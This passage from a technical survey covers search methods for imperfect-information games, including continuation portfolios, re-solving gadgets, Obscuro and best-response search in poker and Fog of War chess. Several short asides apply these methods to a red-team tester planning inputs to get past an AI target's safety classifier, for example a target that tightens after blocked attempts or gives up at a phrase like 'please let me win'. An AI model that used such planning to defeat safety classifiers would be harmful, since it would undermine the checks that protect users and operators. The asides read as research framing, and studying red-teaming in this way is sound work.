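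The proposition can't be applied directly in a large game because it requires the equilibrium strategy that the program is trying to find, and values for an astronomical number of pure strategies. Brown and colleagues replace the equilibrium strategy with a rough approximation and the full set of pure strategies with a handful. The opponent still has many options because it chooses separately at each information set. With ten strategies and 100 information sets at the frontier, there are 10^100 possible combinations.

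### Building the blueprint and the portfolio

The approximation is the blueprint, a strategy for both players that covers the whole game. Brown and colleagues first simplify the game by grouping similar hands and allowing only some bet sizes. They then run a version of counterfactual regret minimization that samples parts of the game tree instead of visiting all of it. Their program never plays the blueprint directly and uses it only to estimate the values of positions beyond the frontier.

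One way to build the opponent's portfolio is to bias the blueprint. For example, the program multiplies the blueprint's probability of folding by ten and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. A player who would fold 10% of the time, call 60% and raise 30% then folds about 53% of the time, calls 32% and raises 16%. Other versions favour calling or raising. In an exact equilibrium, every action that a player sometimes takes does equally well against the other player's strategy, so the biased versions would still be best responses to it. But they would do better than the original blueprint against a searching player who strayed from equilibrium in a way that the bias exploits.

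The other way is to add best responses one at a time. The program starts with only the blueprint in the portfolio and solves the first part of the game. It then computes an approximate best response to that solution, adds it to the portfolio, and solves again, repeating until the portfolio is large enough. Computing a best response takes relatively little compute because the other player's strategy is fixed.

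The blueprint isn't an exact equilibrium, so some of these best responses may exploit its mistakes. The search would then overestimate the opponent and play too cautiously. Brown and colleagues correct for this by lowering the values of any strategy that scores higher against the blueprint than the opponent's own blueprint strategy does.

### Evidence from poker

Flop hold'em ends after the second betting round, which makes it small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. Brown and colleagues used it to test how many strategies a portfolio needs. Their blueprint allowed opening bets of half the pot or the whole pot, but the opponent opened with three quarters of the pot. Earlier programs would have picked one of the two allowed sizes at random and treated the bet as that size.

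With one value per position, the depth-limited search was more exploitable than this rounding method. Exploitability fell as the researchers added values, and with 16 values it was close to that of a strategy that included the three-quarter bet from the start. Searching to the end of the game would have given a slightly better strategy, but the tree would have been about 10,000 times as large.

For full hold'em, Brown and colleagues built the program Modicum. Its blueprint took 700 core hours (a core hour is one processor core running for one hour), and it plays on a four-core computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Baby Tartanian8 used about two million core hours and Slumbot about 250,000. Modicum's portfolio has ten best-response strategies at the end of the first betting round. At the end of the second it has four, which are the blueprint and versions of it biased towards folding, calling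 and raising. From the third round onwards, Modicum solves the rest of the hand.

The table gives Modicum's average winnings per hand, with 95% intervals:

| Version | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only, no search | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with one value per position | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search with a portfolio | 6 ± 5 | 11 ± 9 |

Search with single values produced most of the improvement against Baby Tartanian8. The portfolio added another 16 units, which turned a loss into a win. Against Slumbot, the intervals are too wide to tell whether the portfolio helped.

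In the second betting round, Modicum estimates frontier values with rollouts, playing the rest of the hand many times with each strategy in the portfolio. This would be slow in a longer game, so Brown and colleagues also trained a small neural network to predict the values. With the network, Modicum lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 11 ± 10. This was 17 units worse than with rollouts, a drop about as large as the gain from using a portfolio, though Brown and colleagues call it slightly worse. The network had only two hidden layers of 64 nodes so that it could run fast enough on four cores, and Modicum might have lost by less with a larger one.

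### Comparing the two designs

| | Network that takes ranges | Continuation portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Network input in hold'em | More than 2,000 numbers | 34 numbers |
| Network output | More than 1,000 values | 4 values |
| Evaluations of each frontier position | One for each change of strategy | One |
| Training cost | More than 1,000,000 core hours for DeepStack | 700 core hours for Modicum |
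| Blueprint | Not needed | Needed |

The difference in training compute comes partly from what each network has to learn. A portfolio needs only the values of a few strategies against one fixed blueprint, while a network that takes ranges as input has to learn equilibrium values for every pair of ranges it might be given. Brown and colleagues estimate that in large games, computing an equilibrium takes about 1,000 times as much work as computing a best response.

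Portfolios also allow a wider choice of algorithms. Methods that sample the game tree may change the strategy millions of times in one search, and calling a network after each change would be impractical. Portfolio values don't depend on the strategy before the frontier, so the program can compute them once. But each strategy added to the portfolio makes the search slower, whereas a more accurate network of the same size takes no longer to run.

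In 2018, Brown and colleagues argued that the evidence favoured portfolios, since DeepStack had never beaten a leading program. That argument is now out of date, because ReBeL has beaten both of Modicum's opponents, and Schmid and colleagues list Supremus, an improved version of DeepStack, as beating Slumbot by 176 ± 44. Against Baby Tartanian8, however, ReBeL's margin of 9 ± 4 is hardly different from Modicum's 6 ± 3 (both with standard errors), though ReBeL took much more computation to train.

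Noam Brown was the lead author of both the Modicum paper and the later ReBeL paper, which identifies the blueprint as the weak point of portfolios. The program must compute this strong strategy for the whole game before it can search, so search cannot help create it. ReBeL avoids this problem because each improvement in its network leads to better searches, which provide better training data.

A red-team tester would also need different information for each design. To use ranges, it would need a list of possible safety classifiers and thresholds, with a probability for each. A portfolio would instead require a list of ways the target might behave later in the session, such as keeping its threshold fixed or tightening it after every blocked attempt. The portfolio might be easier to write down, but the tester would also need a blueprint for its own later inputs. Proposition 1 also assumes that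 the opponent picks whatever is worst for the searching player, which a fixed classifier doesn't do. A later section covers portfolios that represent opponents with particular flaws.

### Learning the portfolio

Modicum applies hand-picked biases in the second betting round. Folding, calling and raising are obvious candidates in poker, but other games may not have such natural categories. *Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček, Burch and Lisý, 2023) describes SePoT, a program that learns both the blueprint and the portfolio.

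SePoT's blueprint is a neural network that learns by playing against itself, without search. The training method, Regularized Nash Dynamics, had already matched strong human players at Stratego. SePoT adds a second network, the critic, which takes a complete history, including hidden information, and estimates that history's value for each strategy in the portfolio.

The portfolio consists of modified versions of the blueprint. During training, SePoT records the directions in which the blueprint changes and learns a small set of typical ones. Each strategy in the portfolio is the blueprint moved a fixed distance in one of these directions. The idea is that training moves the blueprint towards better responses to its current opponent, so these directions should lead to strategies worth considering. Kubíček and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees this.

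The critic learns only from games the blueprint has already played, weighting each move up or down according to whether a modified strategy would have made it more or less often.

Kubíček and colleagues also show how to turn a portfolio into a value function that takes ranges. Given both players' ranges, the function assumes that the opponent plays the portfolio strategy that does best against those ranges, and returns the resulting values. In Rock-Paper-Scissors+, if the first player chooses each move a third of the time, the opponent picks Rock, so the function returns 0 for Rock, +1 for Paper and −2 for Scissors. (Their printed formula lets the opponent choose separately for each of the searching player's information sets. That would be strategy fusion here, because the opponent's choice must depend only on what the opponent knows.) A program could generate many random ranges, calculate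 their values this way, and train a network like DeepStack's without solving any positions.

This makes precise a connection that Kovařík and colleagues noticed earlier. They describe a portfolio as a value function that is optimal against only some of the opponent's strategies. Its accuracy therefore depends on which strategies the portfolio contains and how close the blueprint is to equilibrium. Training the critic longer cannot correct either.

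Kubíček and colleagues compared SePoT with the same kind of blueprint network playing without search, using several versions of Battleships and of Goofspiel, a bidding game in which bids stay hidden. Over more than 100,000 games of each version, search improved the average result by a statistically significant amount. In small games where they could measure exploitability, search lowered it or left it unchanged. In a small version of Goofspiel, looking two or three moves ahead worked better than looking one ahead.

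The benefit was greater in Battleships than in most of the Goofspiel tests because SePoT could search more often. Before it can search, SePoT has to list every history consistent with the public information, and in these tests it searched only when the part of the game to be solved contained fewer than 25,000 or 100,000 histories. A full-sized game of Battleships has more than 10^20 possible arrangements once both players have placed their ships. SePoT therefore plays the opening moves from the blueprint alone and searches only after enough shots have ruled out most of the arrangements.

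## Which hidden states the search must include

Suppose the second player in Kuhn poker holds the 1 and the first player has just passed. The first player must have the 2 or the 3. If the search starts from only those two histories, every bet the simulated opponent faces comes from the 1. The opponent can't see the card, but its best response is to call every time, as if it could. Bluffing then loses two chips and passing loses one, so the search never bluffs, although the equilibrium strategy sometimes does.

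To avoid giving away the player's secret, the search has to include deals that the player knows are impossible but the opponent can't rule out. An opponent with the 2 thinks the player may hold the 3, and an opponent with the 3 thinks the player may hold the 2. Adding those two deals makes four histories. Continuing this reasoning, as in the earlier example of an opening bet, adds the last two.

Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2013), in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition*, build this requirement into their definition of a subgame, a part of the game that a program can solve separately. A subgame that contains a history must also contain everything that can follow it and every history that either player can't tell apart from it. (Against an opponent whose strategy is fixed, searching from one's own information set is enough, as the next section explains.)

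### Unsafe re-solving

The program also needs a probability for each history in the subgame. The obvious method is to calculate these probabilities by assuming that both players have followed the blueprint so far, and then solve the subgame. Researchers call this unsafe re-solving because the new strategy can be more exploitable than the blueprint it replaces.

*Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) illustrates the danger with a modified Matching Pennies game. Two players secretly choose Heads or Tails. Player 1 wins one point from player 2 if both choose Heads, two points if both choose Tails, and nothing if their choices differ. In equilibrium, both players choose Heads two thirds of the time, and player 1 wins 2/3 of a point on average.

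Suppose player 2 chooses first, and player 1 re-solves the game before choosing. If player 2 chose Heads with probability p, Heads earns player 1 an average of p and Tails earns 2(1 − p). At p = 2/3, both earn 2/3, so every strategy is a solution, including always choosing Heads. If player 2 expected player 1 to always choose Heads, player 2 would switch to Tails and lose nothing.

A small error in the blueprint makes this outcome certain. If player 2 chooses Heads 68% of the time in the blueprint, player 1's only solution is to always choose Heads. Unsafe re-solving can therefore turn a nearly perfect blueprint into a strategy that gives up everything player 1 could have won.

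### The re-solving gadget

Burch and colleagues solved this problem by giving the opponent an extra choice at the start of the subgame. Later papers call the added moves a gadget. If player 1 is the one searching, the method works as follows:

1. For each of player 2's information sets at the start of the subgame, record what player 2 would get from a best response to player 1's blueprint.
2. Begin a new game with a chance move that picks one of the subgame's starting histories. The probabilities depend on chance and on player 1's earlier strategy, but not on player 2's.
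3. Let player 2, who knows only its own information set, either stop and take the recorded value or continue.
4. If player 2 continues, play proceeds as in the original game.
5. Solve this new game and use player 1's part of the solution.

Player 1 could copy the blueprint, and player 2 would then gain nothing by continuing. So in any solution, player 2 gets no more than the recorded value at any of its information sets. Since no way of entering the subgame has become more profitable, player 2 can't gain by changing its earlier play either. Burch and colleagues proved that the combined strategy is therefore never more exploitable than the blueprint.

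They tested the method on Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two betting rounds. Starting from an almost exact equilibrium, they discarded the strategy for the second round, kept only the recorded values, and used them to re-solve each second round. Exploitability approached zero as they ran more solver iterations. With unsafe re-solving, it levelled off at about 0.08 chips per hand.

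The guarantee doesn't ensure improvement, however. Suppose player 1's blueprint in the modified Matching Pennies chooses Heads half the time. It wins 0.5 on average if player 2 chose Heads and 1 if player 2 chose Tails, and the new strategy must do at least as well in both cases. Choosing Heads with probability q earns q against Heads and 2(1 − q) against Tails, so only q = 1/2 qualifies. The gadget therefore returns the blueprint, which is exploitable by 1/6 of a point, and rules out the equilibrium strategy, which wins only 2/3 against Tails.

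*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) loosens these limits in two ways. One is to replace the recorded values with estimates of what player 2 would get in equilibrium. In the example, player 1 then needs to win at least 2/3 in both cases, and the only solution is the equilibrium strategy. The quality of the result now depends on the accuracy of the estimates. For one version of the gadget, Brown and Sandholm proved that exploitability is at most 2Δ above the lowest level achievable by changing only the subgames, where Δ is the largest error in the estimates.

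Such estimates can be accurate even when the strategies behind them are poor. In flop hold'em, the first player loses 37 thousandths of a big blind per hand in equilibrium. Solving a simplified version of the game, 0.02% of the full size, gave an estimate of 35 thousandths, but the first player's strategy from that solution lost 112 thousandths against a best response.

The other way is to account for the opponent's earlier mistakes. In the game Coin Toss, player 1 sees how a fair coin lands and can either sell it or let player 2 guess which side it shows. Selling gains 0.5 points with heads and loses 0.5 with tails. Player 1 loses one point if the guess is correct and gains one if it is wrong. Player 2 should guess heads 25% of the time, which makes a guess worth as much to player 1 as a sale, whichever side the coin shows. If the payoffs for selling were swapped, player 2 should guess heads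 75% of the time, even though the guessing part of the game would not change.

In Brown and Sandholm's blueprint for Coin Toss, letting player 2 guess is worth 0 to player 1 with heads and 0.5 with tails. Player 1 should sell with heads, and gives away 0.5 by not selling. The search can let player 1 recover this gift without making the mistake worthwhile. If player 2 always guesses, the ordinary gadget requires it to guess heads between 50% and 75% of the time. Allowing for the gift lowers the minimum to the optimal rate of 25%. When several subgames can follow the same mistake, the search has to divide the gift among them.

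Brown and Sandholm compared these methods on a version of flop hold'em. Their blueprints sorted hands on the flop into 200, 2,000 or 30,000 groups, and the search treated every hand separately. The table gives exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per hand:

| Method | 200 groups | 2,000 groups | 30,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, no search | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 |
| Unsafe re-solving | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 |
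| Re-solving gadget | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.1 |
| Gadget with estimated values | 52.6 | 41.9 | 30.1 |
| Same, with gifts and an allowance for errors in the estimates | 49.3 | 38.5 | 9.8 |

Across this and two other poker games, unsafe re-solving improved on the blueprint in eight of nine tests, and in all eight it also did better than the plain gadget. In the ninth, it made the strategy almost ten times as exploitable. Nobody can compute exploitability exactly in full hold'em, so a designer there would have trouble telling whether unsafe re-solving had improved the strategy or made it worse.

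### Many solutions to one gadget game

The gadget's guarantee holds for every equilibrium of the gadget game, but some equilibria are much better than others. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) shows this with another version of Matching Pennies. Player 1 earns one point for matching player 2's choice and nothing for a mismatch, but can also forfeit and lose a point. The blueprint forfeits half the time and chooses Heads half the time, so it averages 0 if player 2 chose Heads and −0.5 if player 2 chose Tails.

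Any strategy that does at least this well in both cases solves the gadget game, because player 2 can then do no better than stop. All four strategies in this table qualify:

| Player 1's strategy | Worst average result | Exploitability in the full game |
|---|---|---|
| Half forfeit, half Heads (the blueprint) | −0.5 | 1 |
| Always Heads | 0 | 0.5 |
| 75% Heads, 25% Tails | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Half Heads, half Tails | 0.5 | 0 |

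If player 2 always stops, what player 1 would do afterwards doesn't affect the score. An algorithm can then settle on a strategy in which player 1 would forfeit if play continued, even though forfeiting is never a good move.

The alternative max-margin gadget selects the strategy with the largest guaranteed improvement over the recorded values. Here its only solution is 75% Heads and 25% Tails, which improves on the blueprint by 0.75 in both cases but is not the equilibrium strategy. Researchers had long considered max-margin the better gadget, although DeepStack's designers found that re-solving worked better in early tests. Kubíček and colleagues offer the explanation that every max-margin solution also solves the re-solving gadget, but the best re-solving solutions may not be max-margin solutions.

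To fix this, they make player 2 continue by mistake with a tiny probability and find the solution that remains as this probability approaches zero. Forfeiting then lowers the expected payoff, so the solution avoids it. But the method doesn't always find the best strategy. If player 2's mistakes are equally likely after Heads and after Tails, every mixture of Heads and Tails still qualifies as a solution. Kubíček and colleagues suggest using the blueprint to set the probability of each mistake.

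The tests used small versions of Goofspiel and Liar's Dice, as well as Leduc hold'em, with 45 blueprints of varying quality for each game. In the best cases, the modified solver cut exploitability by more than 50% compared with ordinary solutions to the same gadget games. With this solver, the re-solving gadget did about as well as unsafe re-solving while keeping its guarantee. Unsafe re-solving helped less as the blueprint improved. The modified solver took more rounds to converge, but stopping it early did no worse than using the ordinary solver.

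### When the public state is too large

All of these methods start by listing every history in the subgame. The smallest subgame that contains the current position is called its common-knowledge set. In two-player hold'em, this set has about 1.6 million histories, which fit easily in memory.

Fog of War chess has far larger sets. Players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes a position in which all the pawns block one another and each side can arrange its other pieces on its first three rows in about 2 × 10^9 ways. A player knows only its own arrangement, so its information set contains about 2 × 10^9 positions. The common-knowledge set contains every combination of the two sides' arrangements, or about 4 × 10^18 positions.

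Positions like this almost never arise, because both players try to gain information. In a sample of 1,000 games, Zhang and Sandholm's program had to consider an average of 17,264 possible positions. But even early in the game, common-knowledge sets can connect boards that look unrelated. In one example, after each side has made two moves, a chain of nine steps links two very different boards. Each step joins two positions that one of the players can't tell apart. There may be no efficient way to decide whether two positions belong to the same set.

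A red-team tester would face a similar chain if the operator adjusted its safeguards based on its beliefs about the tester. The tester would have to consider what the operator might suspect, including suspicions the tester knows to be wrong.

### Limiting the order of knowledge

A program can follow this chain for only a few steps. In the Kuhn poker example, if the second player holds the 1, the order-1 set contains the two deals that player considers possible. The order-2 set adds the deals that the opponent might consider possible, for a total of four, and the order-3 set contains all six.

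*Subgame solving without common knowledge* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2021) introduced knowledge-limited subgame solving. In the tested version, the program discards everything outside the order-2 set. It recomputes its strategy only for its own information set and keeps to the blueprint elsewhere. In Kuhn poker, a player holding the 1 would keep its blueprint strategy for the 2 and the 3. The simulated opponent would still have to account for the possibility that the player holds the 3, so bluffing could work.

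This method can make a strategy more exploitable. Suppose chance picks a number from 1 to 100 and shows it only to the searching player. The two players then play Matching Pennies, and the opponent wins if the pennies match. The blueprint chooses Heads 52% of the time, whatever the number. When the searching player sees a number, it treats its 52% rate for the other 99 numbers as fixed and tries to bring the overall rate down to 50%. Changing its play for one number can't lower the overall rate that far, so it always chooses Tails. It does the same for every number, so an opponent who also chooses Tails wins every time.

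One way to restore the guarantee is to play the current game from the old blueprint and save the search result for later games. Zhang and Sandholm proved that exploitability then never rises, but the search can't improve play in the current game.

In practice, the problem may be rare. Zhang and Sandholm tested the method on nine small games, including versions of Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em and Goofspiel, using deliberately weakened blueprints. The method reduced exploitability in all nine, by about 1% to 100%. Exploitability rose only in a separate, artificial game similar to the one with 100 numbers, from 0.0013 to 0.0098.

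### Obscuro

The program in the 2026 paper, Obscuro, plays Fog of War chess on an ordinary desktop computer. It keeps a list of every position consistent with what it has seen, which usually contains no more than a million. It can't analyse them all, so it works from a few hundred at a time:

1. It starts with the search tree from its previous move. If fewer than 256 of the possible positions are in that tree, it adds others at random.
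2. It discards positions outside the order-2 set. A position stays if, as far as Obscuro knows, the opponent might think it is the real one.
3. It adds the gadget moves and begins solving the resulting game with a variant of counterfactual regret minimization. Unlike the 2021 method, it can change its strategy at every position it keeps.
4. While the solver runs, other processes extend the tree. One player follows its current strategy and the other also tries less promising moves, and the two swap roles after each extension. The search therefore spends no time on positions that neither player is trying to reach.
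5. When time runs out, it chooses among at most three moves.

With five seconds per move, the tree grows to about a million positions and reaches almost 11 moves ahead, counting both players' moves. Zhang and Sandholm proved that this way of extending the tree eventually leads to an equilibrium of any finite two-player zero-sum game, but the proof doesn't cover the shortcuts Obscuro uses elsewhere.

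Some of those shortcuts bring back problems described earlier. When Obscuro adds a random position, it assumes that the opponent can see the whole board there, much like the simulated opponent that made bluffing useless in Kuhn poker. Only positions carried over from earlier searches let it plan around the opponent's uncertainty. At the search frontier, it uses Stockfish, an ordinary chess engine, which gives each position a single value as if both players could see everything. Its blueprint is just the strategy from its previous search, so even a guarantee of doing no worse than the blueprint would mean little. Obscuro also plays the solver's final strategy instead of the average, although only the average is proven to converge. Zhang and Sandholm found that, in the tree Obscuro had searched, the final strategy was typically within about half a pawn of equilibrium.

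Obscuro is nonetheless very strong. It scored 85.1% over 1,000 games against its developers' 2021 program, which had lost 9–1 to the top-rated human at the time. It won 97 of 100 completed games against people rated between 1450 and 2006. It then beat the top-ranked player 16–4, and that player had a night to study the first ten games before playing the last ten. Twenty games are enough to show that Obscuro was the stronger player, but not to rule out a weakness that a patient opponent could find.

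Zhang and Sandholm also switched off individual features and played the full program against each reduced version:

| Change to the reduced version | Full program's score |
|---|---|
| Simple evaluation based on pieces and visible squares, instead of Stockfish | 81.9% |
| No limit on how many moves it can mix | 70.2% |
| Strategy fixed outside its own information set | 58.0% |
| Both players explore when extending the tree | 53.3% |

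The quality of the frontier values made the biggest difference. But even with the simple evaluation, Obscuro scored 55% against the 2021 program, which used Stockfish.

### Training during play

Obscuro, like SePoT, has to list the possible positions before searching. Kubicek and colleagues avoid such lists in their work on test-time learning by continuing to train the program's neural network during the game. At each decision, the program plays out many games from possible current positions and uses policy-gradient learning to adjust the network's strategy to favour moves that do well. After the game, it restores the original network, because changes made for one position would otherwise affect its play in others.

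A second network supplies the positions by generating, one move at a time, a sequence of moves consistent with the available information. A small temporary network decides for the opponent whether to stop or continue in the re-solving gadget. The main network learns less from games in which the opponent would probably have stopped.

The training also limits how far the strategy can move, by penalising differences from a fixed reference strategy called a magnet. Kubicek and colleagues proved that if the magnet has exploitability ε and the penalty has strength η, training on the whole game produces a strategy with exploitability of at most

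ε + R√(4ε/η),

where R is the largest payoff in the game. If the magnet is an exact equilibrium, the strategy remains one. Otherwise the bound can be loose. With payoffs of at most 1, a magnet exploitable by 0.01 and the penalty strength of 0.2 used in the experiments, it allows exploitability of up to about 0.46. It also doesn't carry over to the full game when the program retrains only from its current position without a gadget.

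In small games, extra training improved weak blueprints with every method tested. With the strongest blueprints for Goofspiel and Leduc hold'em, the re-solving gadget slightly increased exploitability. The gadget's guarantee holds only for an exact solution, and a few seconds of training on sampled games gives an approximate one.

In larger games, Kubicek and colleagues tested programs that trained from the current position against opponents that spent the same time on further training from the start of the game. The programs that trained from the current position won more than 80% of their Battleship games. The method used by the Stratego program Ataraxos makes only one update per decision and gained little in Battleship.

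Unsafe re-solving often won by more than the gadget did in these matches. The opponents weren't trying to exploit it, so they were unlikely to reveal the weakness that the gadget guards against. Extra time helped the versions that sampled from the whole public state but seemed to hurt the one that sampled only from the player's own information set. Kubicek and colleagues don't explain this difference. Longer training may have given the simulated opponent more time to adapt to information it shouldn't have had.

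## Searching against an opponent whose strategy is fixed

In Rock-Paper-Scissors+, the equilibrium strategy only breaks even against an opponent who always chooses Rock, while playing Paper would win a point every time. A program that knows its opponent's strategy can look for a best response instead.

Once the opponent's strategy is fixed, the opponent becomes part of the environment, like the shuffle of the cards, and only one decision-maker is left, as Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) note in *Approximate Exploitability*. A strategy is fixed if the opponent would not change it after learning how the other player intends to play. It can still randomise and react to events in the game.

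### Searching from one information set

An equilibrium search includes impossible deals to keep the simulated opponent from responding as if it could see the player's card. A fixed opponent's strategy doesn't change in response to the search.

Suppose again that the second player in Kuhn poker holds the 1 and the first player has passed. This first player always passes at the start, then calls a bet with the 3 and folds the 2. The first player is equally likely to hold either card, so a bluff wins one chip half the time and loses two chips otherwise, for an average loss of half a chip. Passing always loses one chip, so the second player should bluff every time. An opponent who could adapt would start calling with the 2, but this one never will. What the second player would do with the 2 or the 3 makes no difference, and the search needs only the two histories that the second player considers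 possible.

*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) explains that the opponent's strategy must be fixed both before the current position and beyond the search frontier. Knowing the opponent's earlier strategy lets the program calculate its belief about the hidden cards. If the opponent could still choose freely beyond the frontier, its best play there would depend on the player's whole range, and the search would need the entire public state again. In two-player hold'em before the flop, fixing the strategy reduces the number of histories from about 1.6 million to 1,225, one for each hand the opponent might have.

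The player doesn't have to know which fixed strategy it faces. If it can list the candidates and give each a probability, it can treat the opponent's strategy as one more hidden card. A red-team tester facing an unchanging target could therefore search from the set of targets that fit the responses so far, without considering what the operator might suspect about the tester.

### Local best response

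The simplest search of this kind, local best response, looks one action ahead. Lisý and Bowling (2016) introduced it in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, and it later failed to beat DeepStack. Local best response starts by treating all of the opponent's possible hands as equally likely. After each of the opponent's actions, it multiplies each hand's probability by the probability that the opponent would take that action with that hand, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

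To choose its own action, it assumes that nobody will bet again, though the opponent may fold immediately after a bet. If the pot is P, calling costs c, and the program would win with probability w, then calling is worth

wP − (1 − w)c.

If it raises by b, the opponent folds with probability f. The hands that don't fold are usually stronger, so the program recalculates its chance of winning as w′. The raise is worth

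fP + (1 − f)[w′(P + b) − (1 − w′)(c + b)].

Suppose the pot is 4, checking costs nothing, and the program would win 40% of the time, so checking is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If a bet of 4 makes the opponent fold half the time, and the program wins 30% of the time against the remaining hands, the bet is worth 2 + 0.5 × (2.4 − 2.8) = 1.8. The program therefore bets. If no action is worth more than zero, it folds.

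Its winnings are a lower bound on exploitability because it plays legal poker, however crude its estimates, and so can't win more on average than a true best response. Lisý and Bowling tested it on four competition programs and on a fifth that considered few bet sizes but didn't group similar hands together. The table gives its winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand, with 95% intervals no wider than ±152:

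| Opponent | Fold and call only | 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 56 bet sizes, last two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 619 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 574 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 763 | 3,763 |
| Act1 | 407 | 2,429 | 3,302 |
| No grouping of hands | −424 | 1,607 | 2,403 |

Local best response won more from every opponent when it was restricted to checking and calling in the first two rounds. Without that restriction, it tends to bet as soon as it is ahead, which either makes the opponent fold early or commits chips before the remaining cards are known. Against a player who always calls, and with stacks of 200 big blinds, a best response waits for the last card and then goes all in whenever it is more likely to win than lose. It goes all in on half the hands and wins three quarters of those, for an average of 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response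 won 34 big blinds per hand when it could bet in every round and 49 when it had to wait.

Most of the weakness came from how the competition programs grouped hands. Local best response won thousands of units against all four using only pot-sized and all-in bets, which the programs had almost certainly prepared for. Act1 was the least exploitable of the four, although Slumbot had beaten it in direct play.

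The fifth program shows how misleading a failed search can be. Local best response lost 536 units per hand when it could use only the bet sizes the program had prepared for, though a full best response with the same bets would have won 90. With other bet sizes, local best response won 2,403.

Timbers and colleagues criticise the method for sometimes winning less when it has more options. Against Hyperborean 2013, for example, it won 1,048 when it could only fold or call, but 619 when it could also choose among 56 bet sizes. They use a neural network trained against one particular opponent in place of the assumption that betting stops. Their program, approximate best response, runs information-set Monte Carlo tree search and samples the hidden cards from the exact belief implied by the opponent's strategy.

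In no-limit hold'em with two bet sizes, it won 98.9% of what a best response could win from an opponent who acts at random, while local best response won 64.6%. Against an opponent who always calls, it won 69% and local best response won 99.1%, because local best response assumes that the opponent will always call.

The method needs new training for every opponent, and it may never begin to improve. In chess, it learned to beat a version of AlphaZero trained for 50,000 steps, but not versions trained for 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues think the network never found a first win to learn from. A red-team attacker would have the same problem if every attempt ended in the same refusal.

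### Continual depth-limited best response

A program that meets a new opponent during play has no time to train a network against it. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, instead reuse the kind of value function that DeepStack has, which assumes that both players will play optimally from the frontier onwards. Their method, continual depth-limited best response, works as follows:

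1. Build the game tree from the start to the frontier, and make the opponent follow the model everywhere in it.
2. Find the strategy that does best in this tree, using the value function at the frontier.
3. When play reaches the next part of the game, extend the tree. Keep the player's earlier strategy, make the opponent follow the model in the new part too, and optimise only the player's new decisions.
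4. Repeat until the game ends.

The search doesn't need a gadget, since the opponent can't change its earlier play. It runs counterfactual regret minimization because the frontier values change with the player's strategy, so a single pass can't find the answer. Unlike in equilibrium search, the program can use the strategy from the best single round instead of the average.

Milec and colleagues proved that, if the opponent follows the model, the player's average result is at least

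v − nε_R − Kε_V,

where v is the value of the game, meaning what the player would get if both sides played equilibrium strategies. The number of searches is n, and ε_R is the largest error in solving any of them. K is the number of information sets at the frontiers of all searches except the last, and ε_V is the value function's largest error.

The bound guarantees a payoff about as high as an equilibrium strategy would earn against a perfect opponent. Against a flawed opponent, the payoff may be far below that of a best response, and may even be lower than an equilibrium strategy would earn.

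In one of the paper's examples, two players secretly choose Heads or Tails. Player 1 wins a point if the choices match and nothing otherwise, but after two Tails, player 2 can give player 1 ten points instead of one. No sensible player would do this, so in equilibrium both sides choose Heads half the time, and the value of the game is 0.5. The modelled opponent chooses Heads two thirds of the time and always gives away the ten points.

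| Player 1's strategy | Average result against this opponent |
|---|---|
| Always Tails (the best response) | 3.33 |
| Half Heads, half Tails (equilibrium) | 2 |
| Always Heads (the depth-limited search) | 0.67 |

If the frontier comes before the opponent's gift, the value function assigns one point to two Tails. Heads then looks better because the opponent chooses it more often. The result, 0.67, satisfies the bound but is only a third of what the equilibrium strategy would earn.

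The method nonetheless did well against opponents who act at random. The table shows how much of a best response's gain each method achieved, where gain means winnings above the value of the game. The last column is for whichever equilibrium strategy does best against the given opponent.

| Game | Approximate best response | Search, 1 action ahead | Search, 3 actions ahead | Search, 5 actions ahead | Best equilibrium |
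|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc hold'em | 98% | 74.4% | 96% | 97.1% | 32.6% |
| Goofspiel, 4 cards | 97% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% | 77.1% |
| Goofspiel, 5 cards | 95% | 93.5% | 100% | 100% | 50.4% |
| Goofspiel, 6 cards | 97% | 90.7% | 100% | 100% | 45.9% |

Against some other opponents, searching deeper made the results worse. A deeper search can find a small early mistake by the opponent and steer towards it, away from a larger mistake beyond its depth limit.

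In full no-limit hold'em, the method won 1,774 ± 137 units per hand from Slumbot, compared with 1,388 ± 150 for local best response and 1,259 for approximate best response, which has no published interval. All three could bet only the pot or all-in. This Slumbot was newer than the one Lisý and Bowling tested, so the result isn't comparable with their 3,763. ReBeL beat Slumbot by only 45, but it approximates an equilibrium strategy and had no access to Slumbot's probabilities.

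### Mistakes beyond the frontier

Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025) illustrate the weakness with an opponent who hears "please let me win" and gives up one step beyond the search's depth limit. If the value function assumes perfect play beyond that limit, the phrase appears to achieve nothing.

A value function that assumes perfect play would be a serious flaw in a red-team tester. If a perfect target never misbehaves, the function gives every frontier position the same value. The search would then have no basis for choosing one early input over another unless an attempt could succeed before the frontier.

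The paper's solution, Adapting Beyond Depth-limit, builds on the continuation portfolios that Modicum used. At the frontier, the player can still choose from its own portfolio, but the opponent's portfolio contains only the opponent model. When the player is certain of the model, the search works as follows:

1. Start from the histories in the player's own information set, and use the model to calculate how likely each one is.
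2. Build the tree to the frontier.
3. For each frontier history and each strategy in the player's portfolio, estimate the result by playing out the rest of the game against the model several times.
4. At each of the player's information sets on the frontier, choose the portfolio strategy with the best average result. Then work backwards, choosing the best action at each of the player's earlier information sets.

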